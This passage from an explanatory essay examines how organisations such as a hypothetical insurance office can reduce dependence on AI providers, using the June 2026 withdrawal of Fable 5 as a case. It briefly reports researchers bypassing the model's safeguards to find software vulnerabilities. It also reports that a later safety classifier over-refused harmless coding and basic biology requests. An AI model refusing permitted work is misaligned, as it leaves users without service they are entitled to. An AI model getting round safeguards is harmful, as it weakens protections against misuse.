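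Tran uses two imaginary hospitals to show that users also need authority. In one, a committee can suspend an AI system, but the hospital has no safe way to provide the service without it. In the other, switching systems would be easy, but nobody has a duty to consider evidence that the current one is faulty. Good checks would not be enough in either hospital.

Tran calls the practical ability to change course "retained option value". Besides leaving the provider, a user can modify the system, replace one component, return to a simpler process, or end the AI application and keep the underlying service. If the insurance office's model starts omitting flood exclusions, clerks can write the flood summaries while the model continues with theft claims.

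Such options need preparation. Tran regards a tested migration, a funded continuity plan and retained expertise as good evidence that an alternative exists, and a list of other vendors or a contractual right to leave as weaker evidence. The office could run 100 real claims through a second provider's model every quarter and have its reviewers spend about 10 hours checking the results. Tran acknowledges that keeping options open can reduce short-term efficiency. The review does not measure how much preparation helps organisations, so it gives more support to the reasoning for preparing than to any estimate of the benefit.

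### Checks that outlast the provider

Owned checks can fail at the same time as the model they check. If the office had used Fable 5 both to write summaries and to judge them, it would have lost both on the same evening in June. Reaching the judge through a different cloud company would not have helped. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that customers of the major cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because the legal duty fell on the model's supplier.

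The office would still have its labelled cases, its counting program, its saved summaries and its reviewers' knowledge of the policies. A frozen judge on its own computers would also keep working. The fourth premise therefore holds for the parts the office owns, as long as it keeps them up to date and saved the model's results before the withdrawal.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The events of June 2026 put these premises to a practical test.

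| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners |
| June 12 | A US government directive arrives at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and Anthropic disables both models for all customers |
| June 26 | The government allows Mythos 5 to return to some US organisations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
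| July 1 | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own platforms, and cloud companies restore it soon afterwards |

The directive barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available throughout, as Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) also reported.

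This was a fairly mild test of dependence. Fable 5 had been publicly available for only three days, which meant many customers could return to the model they had used the week before. Even so, Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses had already built the models into their production work and had to stop in the middle of tasks.

A customer with a private test set could have used it to choose a substitute. Suppose that before the withdrawal Fable 5 had got 388 of the insurance office's 400 cases right, while Opus 4.8 gets 376 and another company's model 380. If 9 of the other model's 20 errors are in flood claims, the office could use that model for everything else and have clerks write the flood summaries. But marking each candidate's results by hand would take 40 hours. An office that tested possible substitutes every quarter would already have had an answer that Friday evening.

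Finding a substitute also takes good records. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises businesses to find every tool that could call a suspended model, including through aliases and automatic fallbacks. It also advises them to check, before switching, whether their validation procedures, data restrictions or promises to customers require a further review, and to record when access stopped and which substitute they used. Without that record, the insurance office might not know which model wrote a disputed summary.

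The substitute may be exposed to the same risk. DW reported that the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. A second American supplier protects the office better against one company's problems than against a US government decision.

The office could also have used its test set on the returned model, because the service was no longer quite the same. Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the method the Amazon researchers had used. The classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and those requests went to Opus 4.8 instead. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints that the model had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions.

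A total score could easily hide this change. Suppose a software team finds that Fable 5 answers 97 percent of its test cases correctly and Opus 4.8 answers 94 percent. If a tenth of the requests now go to Opus 4.8, the expected score falls only to 96.7 percent, so the team should record which model answers each case. Anthropic notifies users when it blocks a request to Fable 5 and sends it to another model, but *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that before the withdrawal even professional testers could not readily tell which model they were getting. The insurance office would probably have seen little difference, since few claim summaries resemble hacking attempts.

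A test set could not have replaced Fable 5 on work that it did better than the alternatives. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a software project that was making solid progress with Fable 5 but stopped when the model became unavailable, because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were much less accurate on it. A test set would have measured the drop in accuracy, but the work still had to wait for the model to return or for people to take over.

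### Quality, continuity and judgement

The office relies on its provider in three ways, and owned checks reduce them by different amounts.

| The office relies on the provider to | What owned checks change | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Write good summaries (quality) | Reviewers catch 48 of the 60 faulty summaries a month | The model still makes the errors, and the office pays to find them |
| Keep the service running (continuity) | The office can choose a substitute faster and with better evidence | Work stops or slows until the substitute is ready |
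| Say whether the model is good enough and whether it has changed (judgement) | The office can decide both for itself | Its checks miss small changes and unfamiliar errors |

Owned checks help most with judgement, because the office no longer has to take the provider's word for how well the model handles its claims. They help with quality as long as the office has time to correct the errors it finds. They don't provide continuity, which requires another way to do the work, such as a second supplier, a stored model or clerks who can still write summaries by hand. An office that spends its whole budget on testing could be left without a replacement for its model.

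### Stored open-weight models

A provider can't switch off an open-weight model that the office has stored and can run on its own computers. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that organisations use at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different model-producing countries, and keep one open-weight model as a fallback. They want organisations to hold the weights locally, with enough computing power to run them, because a hosting company can cut off access too. For critical work, they also recommend regularly practising the switch.

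Open models still trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its index of general capability. The difference can be large on particular tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, tested with their safeguards off, succeeded six or seven times.

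The gap could be wider on an office's own work. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* compared scores on the Artificial Analysis index and found that the gap varied by release, from 2.2 to 9.8 months. The office therefore needs to test any possible fallback on its own cases.

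Many tasks do not need one of the best models. Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, built an alternative to the Portuguese government's chatbot, which a large technology company provides. Both systems answer questions about public services by searching the government's web pages. The alternative runs on the researchers' own computers and uses Gervásio 70B, a 70-billion-parameter Portuguese adaptation of Meta's Llama 3.3. An AI judge scored both systems' answers to 292 questions on a scale from 0 to 5.

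| System | Direct questions | Wordier versions |
|---|---|---|
| Local model with search | 4.14 | 3.97 |
| Government's commercial chatbot | 4.02 | 4.01 |
| Local model without search | 3.53 | 3.55 |

The local system did about as well as the commercial one, and much of its success came from having the right documents. However, the judge was Llama 3.3, the model Gervásio 70B is derived from, so it may have favoured the local system. The local system also refused 6 percent of the questions it should have answered. The result is encouraging for narrow tasks with good source documents, but people or an unrelated judge should confirm it.

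The researchers ran their system on ten graphics processors. With 100 people using it at once, nearly everyone received a 100-token reply within about half a minute. The largest open models need far more hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits each, its weights alone take up about 1,400 gigabytes, compared with 35 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model. Moonshot AI recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 accelerators, which are specialised AI chips. The insurance office could keep the smaller model ready, but it would probably have to rent the chips for Kimi K3 and would then depend on a hosting company.

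Governments can also restrict open models. In July 2026, after reports that the United States was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, an association representing 179 founders and companies urged officials to keep them available. Woodward and Rogoyski add that China could restrict its companies' future releases. Neither government could delete weights the office had already stored, but a new law might forbid the office from using them.

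During an interruption, the office could also use a stored model as a judge, but a model that had written the summaries would tend to approve its own omissions. The office would therefore need a second stored model, or enough reviewers to do without a judge.

### The argument over AI sovereignty

Governments face the same problem on a larger scale. Many are investing in AI sovereignty, a loose term for a country's ability to decide for itself how it builds and uses AI. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to the best models is becoming part of national defence against cyberattacks, and that the June withdrawal showed how quickly a foreign government can cut off that access. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for developing and running these models.

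Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries run open or licensed models on domestic computers, build the skill to test them, and negotiate guarantees of access. They don't think most countries should try to train competing models, because the cost is too high and keeps rising. They roughly estimate that the domestic computers would cost a whole country tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that testing models and training people would cost tens of millions a year.

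They also answer several objections to their argument:

- Export controls on AI may fail, as controls on encryption did in the 1990s. They reply that a country could still lose access for months or years before the controls failed.
- Progress may level off, in which case an older model would be good enough for longer. They consider it unwise to plan on this, since earlier predictions of a plateau have repeatedly proved premature.
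- The June withdrawal may have been a one-off. They expect governments to reuse a power once they have shown that it works.

The request to limit GPT-5.6 gives the last reply some support, but Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge they are generalising from a single case. For the insurance office, the objection about progress matters most, because losing access to the newest model would do the office little harm if an older stored model already handles its claims well.

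In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford University brief, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) surveyed products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI that promise sovereignty. They found real benefits. Customers can keep sensitive data in their own country, and one Microsoft service lets them hold the encryption keys and revoke access. Some local developers have also gained their first access to advanced chips. A few cloud systems run entirely disconnected from the supplier's global network, which could keep them working if the supplier cut off its other services.

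But the brief concludes that these products often shift dependence rather than remove it. A country that builds on Nvidia's chips and software may have to rewrite much of its code to switch to another supplier. OpenAI's customers can adapt its models to local needs, but can't inspect or modify the underlying systems. Smaller local suppliers also tend to rely on foreign chips, cloud services or models. Tran warns that a domestic provider is not necessarily easier to leave than a foreign one.

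Meinhardt and colleagues relied on public information, so their survey is better evidence of what companies offer than of how well the products work in a crisis. Their institute has received money from four of the five companies, and one of the researchers consults for Google. They still criticize all five companies in the brief.

These products mainly address where the insurance office's data goes and who can access it. A model run by local staff in a local data centre can still leave out a flood exclusion, so the office would still need the same test cases and reviewers.

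### Shared and independent checkers

A freelancer who summarises contracts can't afford a stored judge, a second supplier and a panel of labellers. Small users could share the cost of checking or rely on an outside body. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines one possible kind of outside body, the independent verification organisation. This would be a licensed group of experts that tests whether an AI system meets set requirements.

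Unlike a small user, these organisations could employ specialists and, with suitable legal powers, obtain information that a developer keeps from its customers. Kalkar and colleagues describe how auditors in Michigan struggled to examine a state unemployment system because the agency that ran it relied on an outside developer for the data.

However, Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding by outside evaluators should apply only to the version, use and setting they tested. A finding about one insurer's flood claims would not carry over to another insurer with different policies, and the evaluators would have to review it when the provider updated the model. A small user would therefore still need some way to notice changes.

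Recent laws and proposals in the United States mostly concern other risks. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, but only for catastrophic risks. California has created a system for approving verification organisations but does not require anyone to use them. Connecticut's pilot programme, which can approve up to five organisations to assess AI systems, is closer to what ordinary users need. Kalkar and colleagues warn that a profession built around the largest developers may be poorly equipped to help the organisations that use those developers' models.

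Using a verification organisation also creates a new dependence. If developers choose and pay their own evaluators, the evaluators have a reason to be lenient. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could switch to a more lenient one. They propose that companies pay into a common fund, whose administrator would choose the evaluator.

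A common fund would not solve the shortage of qualified evaluators. Many move in the same professional circles as the developers' staff and share their ideas about risk, so they may overlook the same problems. If a hundred small insurers relied on one organisation that had never considered home batteries, all of them could miss the same exclusion. Kalkar and colleagues suggest adding test cases to evaluators' routine work without telling them, much as the insurance office does with seeded errors.

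Small insurers could also build a test set together. If two people each spend six minutes labelling each of 400 cases, the work takes 80 hours, or eight hours per office if ten offices share it equally. They would have to agree on labelling rules, remove customers' details and leave out cases that depend on one company's unusual policies. The cases would also be more likely to leak, because ten offices would hold them.

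Each office should therefore keep some cases of its own. Suppose a model gets 3 percent of cases wrong on the shared test but 5 of 40 wrong on one office's own cases. If the 3 percent rate applied to that office's work, a result at least this bad would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. The office should recheck its expected answers and, if they are right, stop relying on the shared result for its own policies.
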